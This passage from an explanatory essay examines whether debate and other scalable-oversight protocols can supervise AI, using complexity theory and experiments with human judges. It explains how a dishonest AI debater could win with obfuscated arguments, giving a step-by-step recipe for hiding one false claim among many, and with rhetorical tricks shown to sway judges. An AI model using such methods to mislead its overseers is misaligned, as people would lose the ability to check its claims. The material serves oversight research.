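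The formula also describes growth in n, but these standards keep n at 256 and become more secure by adding components. The computation the new algorithm needs rises steeply with the number of components. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore told organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, since they were more likely to cause harm by making a mistake while rushing to change keys. CIRG expects improvements to the algorithm, but whether these will reduce the computation needed at real key sizes is an open question.

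Security proofs have the same weakness as this attack. In theory, a reduction is acceptable even if it multiplies the running time by n¹⁰. With n = 1,000, it turns a fast attack on a cipher into a lattice algorithm that is 10³⁰ times slower. Such a slow algorithm could exist without contradicting what anyone believes about lattices, so the proof gives no assurance at that key size. Designers have also used settings to which no known reduction applies. They choose key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks need.

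### Why NP-hardness is not enough

A cipher that is secure as long as P ≠ NP would be much better. *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2005) shows that the most natural way to get one is unlikely to work. The result covers non-adaptive reductions, which fix all their random questions before receiving any answers, as in the discrete-logarithm example. If such a reduction reduced the worst case of an NP-complete problem to typical instances of a problem in NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. In the debate game, three alternating moves would then be as powerful as any larger fixed number. Most theorists think this is false, so they don't expect such a reduction to exist.

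The theorem does not rule out reductions that choose each question in light of the previous answers, or that start from stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. Ilango and Lombardi take the second approach. They show that obfuscation, a way to scramble a program so that it still works but its inner workings are hidden, can serve as a general reduction from worst-case assumptions to several kinds of cryptography. Their result also assumes that secure obfuscation is possible.

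So even in the field that depends most on computational hardness, NP-completeness by itself has not given anyone a secure cipher.

### Five possible worlds

Impagliazzo described five worlds to show how the difficulty of problems in the worst case could differ from their difficulty in the typical case. All five remain compatible with what theorists have proved. He illustrated them with Professor Grouse, a teacher who wants to humiliate the young mathematician Gauss by setting him a problem he can't solve. Grouse has to be able to show the class a solution afterwards, so he can only set problems whose solutions are easy to check.

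| World | What holds there | What Grouse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as good | Nothing, since Gauss can find any answer that Grouse can check |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist but are hard to find | Perhaps spend a week finding a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but not with their answers | Set a problem that neither of them can solve |
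| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers can't agree on a secret in public | Set a problem that only he can solve |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography works | Agree aloud with a favourite pupil on a problem that only the two of them can solve |

Impagliazzo thought our world looked most like Cryptomania, because RSA was secure as far as anyone knew. For an engineer with ordinary problems, Heuristica would at first seem as good as Algorithmica, since problems that arise in practice are presumably not chosen to be hard.

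He then gave two reasons for doubt. In Heuristica, the time to solve a problem can depend on how long someone spent finding it. If solving a problem takes twice as long as finding it, and each solution leads to the next problem, the total time invested triples every round. After 20 rounds, it has grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

His second reason concerns circuit design. A program might correctly check most circuits but fail on a few rare ones. An engineer wants the smallest circuit that works, and the smallest circuits could be those rare ones, so the search for a good design can unintentionally select hard instances. Finding the smallest circuit involves two alternations of "there is" and "for all", like a two-move debate. Impagliazzo called it a central problem whether problems higher in the hierarchy would be easy on typical instances if all NP problems were. A debate with more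 moves reaches those higher levels, so good results on typical NP problems might not extend to it.

In 2022, Fortnow gave the name Optiland to the world computing seems to be heading toward, where we get most of the practical benefits of P = NP without losing cryptography. He thought then that it would be a long while before an AI system could fill in the details of one of his proofs. By November 2026, AI was finding the proofs itself, and he wrote on his blog, Computational Complexity, that we were running out of real problems, other than breaking codes, for which we would still need P = NP.

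No one has proved that Optiland can last. It depends on useful problems having helpful structure and ciphers lacking it, and the evidence that ciphers lack it is mostly that people have tried to break them and failed. In 1995 Impagliazzo attributed confidence that factoring is hard to "our ignorance of any good method" after 20 years of research. He added that algorithms had improved vastly over the same 20 years, and that researchers had just broken the earliest recommended key size.

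Such evidence can change quickly, as it did in the weeks before December 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had been there all along. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the main post-quantum standards. They also said that, in cryptography, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". In keeping with this approach, CIRG recommends combining ciphers with different mathematical foundations and making each one easy to replace.

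### Who chooses the instances

When an engineer turns a circuit into a SAT formula, nobody has selected the formula for its difficulty, and CDCL usually solves it. In cryptography, the person who generates a key uses a method chosen to make the resulting problem hard for everyone else.

Supervising AI involves both situations. The question usually comes from ordinary work, such as whether a company's records show a crime. But the models choose the arguments, and a dishonest debater has an incentive to choose steps that the judge and the other debater can't check, which is the concern behind obfuscated arguments. For example, it could multiply two large primes and make its case depend on the factors of the product. An honest opponent with the same abilities would then have to factor the product, as a codebreaker would.

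How serious this is depends partly on which of Impagliazzo's worlds we live in. In Heuristica, a dishonest debater would need about as much effort to find a hard step as its opponent would to resolve it, so two equally capable models would be fairly matched. In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, the dishonest side can produce hard steps with little computation. Pessiland may be just as bad for debate, even though it is useless for cryptography, because a liar doesn't need to know the answer if confusing the judge is enough to win.

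Training rewards whatever arguments win, so it could select for uncheckable ones even if the model doesn't plan to produce them, just as a search for small circuits could select the ones a checker gets wrong. The success of SAT solvers is a reason to be hopeful about the questions people will ask, but much less so about the arguments a dishonest model will give in reply.

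## Is a human judge like a polynomial-time algorithm?

The proofs behind the ranking replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and never makes a mistake. Premise (B) is that this substitution does little harm.

### Fixed limits

A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* called the assumption that humans can solve everything in P "pretty wrong". They said they could solve any SAT problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though SAT is NP-complete, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is a problem in P. A complexity class limits how fast the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, whereas a person has a fixed amount of both.

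Taken literally, the assumption also implies, absurdly, that nobody needs scalable oversight. If people can solve every problem in P, and no physical machine can solve anything outside P in practice, then machines can never solve a problem that people can't.

Another commenter pointed out that a problem can be in P without anyone knowing how to solve it. A program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to find a proof. Similarly, an AI system might estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine by inventing a better way to solve the equations for airflow. That problem was already in P, but people hadn't written the program. An AI system can therefore be far more capable than its judge even if it only solves problems in P.

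With fixed limits, the ranking is hard even to state. There are only finitely many yes-or-no questions short enough for a person to read in a day, so in principle a program could look up each answer in a table. That puts the whole set in P, and therefore in every larger class on the list. PSPACE, EXP and R differ only when questions can grow without limit, and a person can only judge questions up to some length.

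The first commenter defended the proofs as analogies for how each scheme works, and as analogies they still hold when the judge's limits are fixed. Suppose a judge has time to check 20 short claims. Alone, the judge can check 20 steps of a calculation. If Alice and Bob keep halving the disputed part, as they did when counting primes, 20 rounds reduce a dispute about a million steps to a single step. We can calculate this large advantage without referring to PSPACE.

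The order of the list is less reliable. For a judge with fixed limits, protocols should be compared by how much they can do within those limits, which depends on constants that the complexity classes leave out. Two protocols could both reach PSPACE even if one required the judge to check 20 claims and the other required 20,000.

### Human judgement as a black box

Unlike an algorithm, a person's judgement can't be written out as code for anyone to inspect. Theorists therefore model it as an oracle, a black box that we can query without seeing how it produces its answers. A result relativises if it still holds when everyone involved can query the same oracle.

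Relativisation explains why researchers don't simply use interactive proofs, which need only one model. A small example shows the algebra that those proofs rely on. Suppose a prover claims that exactly three of the four settings of x and y satisfy "x or y". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "x or y" has the same value as

x + y − xy

and the claim is that this expression adds up to 3 over the four settings. The verifier checks it as follows:

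1. The verifier asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The honest answer is x + 1, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1. These add up to 3, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover must now defend a total of 6, and gives the expression for x = 5 as a formula in y, which is 5 − 4y. This gives 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
3. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7. The prover's formula gives −23. The verifier calculates 5 + 7 − 35 directly and also gets −23.

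A prover who claimed a total of 4 would have to give a wrong formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so if the verifier picks x from a large range, the wrong formula almost certainly gives a wrong total there. The prover then has to defend that total, and the verifier will almost certainly catch the lie by the last step. With 100 variables, this takes 100 rounds instead of checking about 10³⁰ settings. The full proof for PSPACE adds more steps of the same kind.

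The last step requires the value of the formula at x = 5 and y = 7, although x and y were supposed to be true or false. We can compute x + y − xy at those numbers. But suppose the formula includes a human judgement about whether a contract is fair, where x is true if the contract contains a certain clause. A person can judge the contract with or without the clause, but the question has no meaning when x is 5.

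Debate avoids this problem because its players only choose ordinary values, so the judge can ask the person about the final position. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the UK AISI alignment team as saying that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The team offers this as a rule of thumb and would welcome an exception.

So only debate's proof works when human judgement is part of the problem. This is a useful theoretical result, and the ranking by class doesn't show it. But relativisation doesn't help much in choosing among the schemes on Hubinger's list. His simulations of Turing machines should also work with a black box, because H can consult it whenever the machine does, as long as the questions are short enough to read.

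The same issue arises for cross-examination. Theorists had shown that a verifier who questions two provers separately can reach NEXP, but *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that this proof doesn't relativise either. Cross-examination reaches NEXP without algebra by making the debaters compete. Fortnow also reports that Bouland, Huang and colleagues recently constructed a black box with which a single prover can't always convince a verifier of what a quantum computer could work out efficiently. Together with other recent work, their result gives the first black box for which several separated provers can do more than one. So questioning models separately can help even without algebra, although these artificial black boxes may have little in common with human judgement.

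### When one model is enough

Chen and colleagues want to use a single model, because debate assumes that its two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every task involving a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the box, the verifier has to check every answer.

Many tasks may be more forgiving. Suppose the result would stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers were different. One of the protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* then works like this:

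- The model carries out the whole task and lists every question it calls for a person to answer, together with the answers.
- It sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't change the list later.
- It proves, using standard cryptography, that these answers lead to the result it claims.
- The verifier picks 2/ε questions at random and checks the model's answers against a person's.

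If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the chance that the sample contains none of them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), or about 14 per cent. Repeating the procedure reduces this chance further. With ε at 1 per cent, the person answers 200 questions, whether the full task involves ten thousand or ten million.

The condition on the task is demanding. Chen and colleagues open with the example of a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. In a contract with 1,000 clauses, changing the answer about one clause changes the result. Taking the majority view of five people on each clause doesn't solve this, because changing three of the 5,000 answers could still reverse the result. The fraction ε would therefore have to be below 0.06 per cent, and the verifier would need more than 3,300 human answers. Chen and colleagues think redundancy could make many tasks robust, but they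 leave it to future work to determine which realistic tasks qualify.

Another protocol asks the black box only one question. It requires the box to behave like a simple polynomial and give meaningful answers at points such as x = 5. A database can be extended to do this, but a person can't.

### How much of a debate the judge has to read

Premise (B) would be easier to accept if the judge had very little to do. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a problem f, or DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict when the honest side plays perfectly. Their main theorem is:

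PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

Here n is the length of the question. PSPACE/poly contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory and a hint of polynomial length, where the hint depends only on n. The theorem means that if debate can decide a problem efficiently, it can do so with a judge who reads at most a constant multiple of log n bits.

The proof uses circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. If a circuit with s gates solves the problem, then

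DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3

Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her list or points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits for Bob's pointer and three more for the values of that gate and its two inputs. With about a million gates, this comes to 23 bits. To cover all of PSPACE/poly, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same method to the judge's own calculation. Alice and Bob hold an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the calculation the judge would use to decide it, and Bob points to an error in that calculation.

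For a question of a million bits, their upper bound on how many bits must be read depends on how much calculating the original judge had to do. It is 43 bits if that takes n² gates, where n is the length of the question, and about 202 if it takes n¹⁰. Even 202 bits is very little to read, but it is more than the 20 or so that they say are enough however complex the problem. That figure is their lower bound for any problem that depends on every bit of the question.

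The theorem doesn't cover whether the judge gets those bits right. Suppose an argument has a million steps that each need a human judgement, and the judge would be right about 99.999 per cent of them and wrong about the other ten. If one of those ten is a sound step that the judge would reject, Bob can point to it and win against an honest Alice. Because Bob chooses which step the judge examines, a judge who would be right about almost every step can still decide almost every debate wrongly.

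A human judgement also takes more than three bits of reading. A judge deciding whether a 500-word paragraph supports a conclusion has to read the paragraph, which is about 24,000 bits of plain text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how the reading budget changes when the question involves human values or when the judge is opaque, such as a language model. They also ask whether debates between real models show the same logarithmic scaling.

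In the early 1990s, theorists showed that a debate judge who chooses at random where to look can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading only a constant number of bits from the transcript. *The Revitalized Relationship Between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP, and PSpace* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) shows that when a random black box is involved, such debates can do strictly less than interactive proofs with a single prover. So the form of debate in which the judge reads the least loses its power when the judge can't see inside part of the problem.

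*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### An experiment with biased debaters

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks can sway human judges. They had language models write debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each story had one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a trick. The tricks were repeatedly returning to facts from the opening speeches, adding unnecessary words and supporting detail, relying on a logical fallacy,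 and using legal and forensic jargon. Each side used the trick in half of these debates.

After exclusions, 369 people remained. Each had judged one debate without seeing the original story, and 297 of the debates contained a trick. On average, the tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. About 59 per cent of the 297 judges chose the side using the trick. The share was 67 per cent when that side spoke first and 50 per cent when it spoke second. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

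Only 30 per cent of judges correctly identified the side using a trick. Those judges chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges.

The judges were also right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when the accuser spoke second. The speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so differences between the stories may explain part of this gap. The two figures average 52 per cent, which is close to chance, but Liu and colleagues meant the task to be difficult, and for each story they picked the innocent suspect whom readers were most inclined to blame.

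The size of the effect is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues screened the debates with six language models and kept a trick only if it changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the other, so a randomly chosen trick would probably have a smaller effect. But they also told the debating models which tricks to use, and models trained to win debates might find better ones.

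A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the trick, because Liu and colleagues took the speeches from the plain debate and rewrote only those of the side using it. The experiment therefore shows that judges are susceptible to these tricks, but not whether an opponent could expose them. Judges who noticed the trick were less likely to side with the debater using it, which suggests that a good reply might help, though these judges may just have been more careful readers.

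Judges in earlier trials may also have had an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed work that had seemed to show that simple oversight protocols are effective. They concluded that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't.

### Why systematic mistakes are worse than random ones

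If judges made independent random mistakes, we could reduce errors by adding judges and taking the majority answer. With 101 judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all share the same misconception, the majority is no better than one judge.

Irving has explained why this kind of error is a problem even before anyone chooses a protocol. He thinks of debate and amplification as ways to speed up a huge calculation that uses human judgements. In principle, we could do the whole calculation without a protocol by following every branch of the argument. If people are systematically biased, the full calculation may give the wrong answer, and a perfect debate would only reach it faster. His example is the plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, since people "love to be optimistic" that new safety schemes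 might work.

This affects every protocol on Hubinger's list. A larger complexity class lets the judge's strategy reach harder problems, but it can't correct a strategy that relies on biased judgements. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues, similarly warns that debate and recursive reward modelling may not work on tasks without clear criteria, because these protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

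### Protocols that allow for mistakes

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. The paper assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, and Bob may change the judge's answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors within that limit.

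This depends on what "a fraction of questions" means. People might misjudge only one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could ask almost only those questions. We could instead measure the fraction over the questions debaters actually ask, which are easy to record, but people may be much less reliable on those.

Bob also has to decide in advance which answers he would reject, and a full list would be far too long to write down. The proposal borrows from cross-examination and uses a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff. The judge can ask Cliff about any question, and Cliff is reset after each one so that his choices stay consistent. Random samples show whether he rejects too many answers. But Cliff would need to have thought through much of the debate before it started.

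Commenters raised two further objections. One asked how to measure ε without correct answers to compare with. The respondent said that larger teams of experts with more time can provide better answers in some cases. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little, which the respondent admitted "isn't amazing". The second objection was that a claim may depend on a handful of crucial judgements. Those would be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could rewrite them all and Alice would lose even if she was right. The single-prover protocols have the same weakness in the contract example, because they can tolerate errors only when no small group of judgements decides the result.

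*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes the judge's own mistakes part of the calculation. One model makes a claim, and a person tests it with a series of checks. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

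q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person keeps a score that starts at 1, divides it by q̄ each time the claim passes a check, and rejects the claim if it fails one. If the person accepts only once the score reaches 1/δ, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the model does. But each extra check is another chance for a mistake to make the person reject a true claim.

Zhang and colleagues describe a conference schedule that an AI system says has no conflicts. The organiser checks one requirement chosen at random, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. If there are 20 requirements and only one fails, a check done without error misses the problem 19 times in 20. They also mention a test for the product of two large tables of numbers, which multiplies both sides by a random column and compares the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time.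 The table applies their formulas to both cases with δ at 5 per cent, assuming the model always supplies the right information.

| Check | Carried out correctly (c) | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 schedule requirements | 95% | 62 | 4% |
| One of 20 schedule requirements | 99.9% | 59 | 94% |
| Random test of a product | 95% | 5 | 77% |
| Random test of a product | 99% | 5 | 95% |

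An organiser who gets 95 per cent of checks right has almost no guarantee of accepting a good schedule. Going through the list once would take only 20 checks, give the same protection against a bad schedule, and raise the guaranteed chance of accepting a good one to 36 per cent. Random checks are much more useful when each has a good chance of exposing any false claim, as in the product test. Most arguments in ordinary language have no known test like that.

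The value of c is also hard to establish because it must hold whatever the model has just replied. A model can lower c if it can make a check more confusing by adding jargon or detail, and similar changes shifted the verdicts in the detective debates. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the verifier in their simulations, so they have no estimate of c for people.

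## Do trained models play optimally, and what does honest play cost?

Premise (C) is that trained models play close to optimally. The proofs behind the ranking depend on this premise because they describe only equilibrium, where no model could do better by changing its strategy.

One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* thought the proofs don't cover any model we could train, because reaching these equilibria would mean solving problems outside P, which no physical machine can do in practice.

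One reply was that P in these proofs stands for whatever the human judge can do alone. On that reading, the argument starts from the much less plausible claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't. The commenter answered that this reading doesn't fit the proofs, because the human in them solves problems in P that aren't typical human problems. Another reply was that the argument assumes PSPACE is larger than P, which nobody has proved.

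The most practical reply was that trained models won't play optimally, but it is still useful to know what would happen if they did. Replying this way means accepting the conclusion, as Hubinger did when he said the schemes need guarantees that hold away from equilibrium.

Even slightly imperfect play can matter a lot, because a single mistake can reverse the verdict in the game behind the PSPACE proof. Suppose the honest side of a debate has to make 100 moves and finds the right one 99 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will play only 37 per cent of debates without a mistake.

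### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe trials in which people debated and judged physics questions. The researchers chose judges who reasoned carefully but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them. When dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, for example, the researchers made both sides list separate claims and argue about one at a time. They added cross-examination when dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous words.

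One tactic still worked after every change. A dishonest debater could break a false claim into many steps, at least one of which was wrong, and neither debater would know which. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Prime numbers provide a simple example. If N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime. The calculation doesn't reveal the factors, 3 and 5. A computer can quickly run similar tests on a 600-digit number, but no publicly known method can factor a well-chosen number of that size in practice.

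Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob has run the test and knows she is wrong, but he can't tell which range to challenge. If he picks one at random, the judge will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. But they also give a general recipe. Let F be a false claim that Alice wants to defend. She picks an open question A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. She then splits each of these claims using two more open questions, B and C:

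1. B implies A.
2. If "B implies A" is true, then A is true.
3. C implies that A implies F.
4. If "C implies that A implies F" is true, then A implies F.

Claims 1 and 2 together prove A, and claims 3 and 4 together prove that A implies F. In logic, "X implies Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so we can work out which claim is wrong in each case:

| A | B | C | Wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
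| True | Either | True | 3 |
| True | Either | False | 4 |
| False | True | Either | 1 |
| False | False | Either | 2 |

There is always exactly one wrong claim, and each claim is equally likely to be it. If Alice keeps splitting for ten levels, there are 1,024 claims at the bottom and still only one is wrong. To find it, Bob would have to settle an open question at every level.

The judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones can be as long. An honest opponent can only say that an obfuscated argument has a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano drafted two honest arguments about their physics problems, and each reached about 30 steps before it was half written. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step.

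They thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had studied, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Models may be better or worse than people at constructing such arguments.

These trials don't contradict the PSPACE theorem, because an optimal Bob would know which claim was wrong. But Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, a version of NP in which the judge can make random choices and has a small chance of error. Cross-examination doesn't change this, so its advantage over ordinary debate in Hubinger's list (NEXP instead of PSPACE) disappears under that limit. Amplification has a similar problem, because someone can split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer.

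### Interactive proofs with a feasible prover

Theorists working on interactive proofs had already dealt with honest play that requires an infeasible amount of computation. The proof that interactive proofs can solve every problem in PSPACE assumes a prover with unlimited computing power. In the earlier example, the prover added up the values of "x or y" over four settings. With 100 variables, an honest prover would have to add up about 10³⁰ values, which no machine could do, even though the verifier's part is easy.

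In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced doubly efficient proofs, in which the honest prover also does only polynomial work. They had in mind a customer who pays someone else to run a long computation and wants to check the result in much less time than the computation takes. Their verifier reduces a claim about a circuit's output to a claim about the layer of gates below, and repeats this until it reaches a claim about the input, which it can check directly.

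These proofs cover only computations that the prover could feasibly carry out, so their complexity class is much smaller than PSPACE. But a real computer can produce them. They still rely on algebra, so they don't work when part of the computation is a human judgement.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues brought the same idea to debate in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their protocol needs no algebra because the two models compete. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post about this work, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher tells an AI system to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear flaws and combine the rest. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement, and a person can't check every study. The debate has three steps:

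1. Alice follows the instructions and writes down everything she does, including her prediction of what a person would say about each study.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If the task takes T steps, the honest side needs on the order of T log T steps to win, however much computing power the other side has. For a task with a million steps, that is about 20 million steps, ignoring constant factors. Bob can find any mistake by doing the task himself and comparing the results. Alice can't use the prime-number trick, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

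People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another version of the protocol has Alice predict the probability of each answer. If Bob challenges a prediction, the judge estimates the probability by collecting many human answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate this version with its constants. Where K measures how strongly errors in the predictions can affect the final result, the judge needs about

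192 · (150K)² · log 100

answers. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, this is about 20 million answers to settle one challenge. The theory counts this as a constant because it doesn't grow with the length of the task. A practical version could probably settle for a rougher estimate, but "a constant number of human judgements" can still be far more than anyone could collect.

A more basic limitation is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. An AI system might answer a question quickly using patterns it learned from an enormous amount of text, but a justification a person could follow might be about as long as that text.

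Alice can shorten her argument by spelling out only the part Bob disputes, but then Bob has to know which step to pick, so she can use an obfuscated argument again. Suppose her own argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person. The full argument would have a million steps. If she writes down her 1,000 steps and justifies only the one Bob picks, the total is 2,000.

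*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob set traps. In the prime-number example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Since he would know the answer, he could expose her if she confidently gave a wrong one. This works only if Alice can't tell the trap from a real question, and for some kinds of question Bob has no efficient way to make a trap. A commenter asked why Alice wouldn't just say she didn't know. The reply was that nobody had worked out how to make this protocol work, but that a different one with better properties was forthcoming.

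### Prover–estimator debate

The next protocol, prover–estimator debate, appeared in 2025. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. He only has to give reasonable probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's estimate.
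2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob estimates how likely each is to be true and how they depend on one another.
3. Bob's new estimates imply a new probability for the original claim. Alice says whether his old estimate was too low, too high or about right. If she says it was too low, she gains the new probability minus the old one. If she says it was too high, she gains the old one minus the new one. Bob loses whatever she gains.
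4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat the process on it. Each round counts for more than the one before.
5. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's new estimate.

Suppose Alice makes a false claim that requires ten subclaims to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing.

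But a dishonest Bob can say the same thing when the claim is true. If Alice knows that all ten subclaims are true, she gains only 0.1 by picking any of them, even though Bob was completely wrong about the main claim. If each subclaim depends on ten more, Bob's error can shrink to 0.01 in the next round, and to 0.00001 after five rounds.

The protocol therefore needs the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of changing, the conclusion has at most a probability

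ρ · ε

of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of deciding whether most studies support a drug. Suppose 20 out of 30 studies are favourable. It would take five reversals to remove the majority. If we choose those five at random from the 20, each study has a one in four chance of changing while the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ = 4. When the conclusion needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10.

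With ρ = 4, Bob's error shrinks by at most a factor of four per round, so after five rounds it is at least about one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000. In training, the size of this error determines roughly how many debates the models need before honesty noticeably affects their rewards.

If no stable argument is available, an honest Alice can lose even when she knows the answer and can justify every subclaim. Bob can still defeat a false answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The problem could still rule out many important tasks, such as checking a contract in which every clause matters. For mathematics, they suggest having the debaters write proofs that a computer can check, and using prover–estimator debate only for less exact claims.

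The main theorem says that, after d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Bob can keep any Alice's average reward down to

(share of questions she gets right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where he can make η smaller by doing more work. With q subclaims per round and questions of n bits, he needs a circuit with on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

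gates, each of which can consult Alice's own strategy. Take ten subclaims per round, five rounds, questions of 1,000 bits and a very stable argument with ρ = 2. Even if η is 1/64, which is already as large as an honest Alice's guaranteed reward, the formula gives about 10¹⁸ gates. The full argument has only 100,000 steps at the bottom level, so writing it all out would be much cheaper. The theorem offers savings only for much larger arguments. A trained Bob might need far less than this, but the theorem doesn't show that.

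The theorem also doesn't show how to find Bob's strategy. The proof constructs it through a series of corrections, each of which requires knowing the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this procedure would take exponential computing power. They prove that a computationally feasible honest strategy exists, but leave open whether training would find it.

They do partly answer the demand for guarantees away from equilibrium. A dishonest Alice can't earn much against a good Bob, so developers could use her average reward to check whether training had worked. But if Bob has learned to play badly, Alice could earn a high reward by lying. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure that the judge will be right about any particular one.

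The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake, and became coauthors on the July 2026 revision.

| Protocol | Work for the honest side | Problems covered | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Can be exponential | PSPACE | The honest side may be unable to find the flaw |
| Debate with cross-examination | Unlimited | NEXP | The same |
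| Doubly-efficient debate | Slightly more than doing the task | MA, with human judgement as a black box | Needs the full argument in human-sized steps |
| Prover–estimator debate | For Bob, a polynomial multiple of Alice's work if q is fixed | Those with checkable proofs of both "yes" and "no" answers | Rejects correct arguments that aren't stable |

The two later protocols rank below earlier ones by complexity class, since theorists believe that the problems they cover are only a small part of PSPACE. Researchers developed them because reaching the larger classes required debaters that nobody could build. This is evidence against using the ranking to choose a protocol, although complexity theory allowed researchers to state the problem precisely and look for a solution.

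### The cost of reaching agreement

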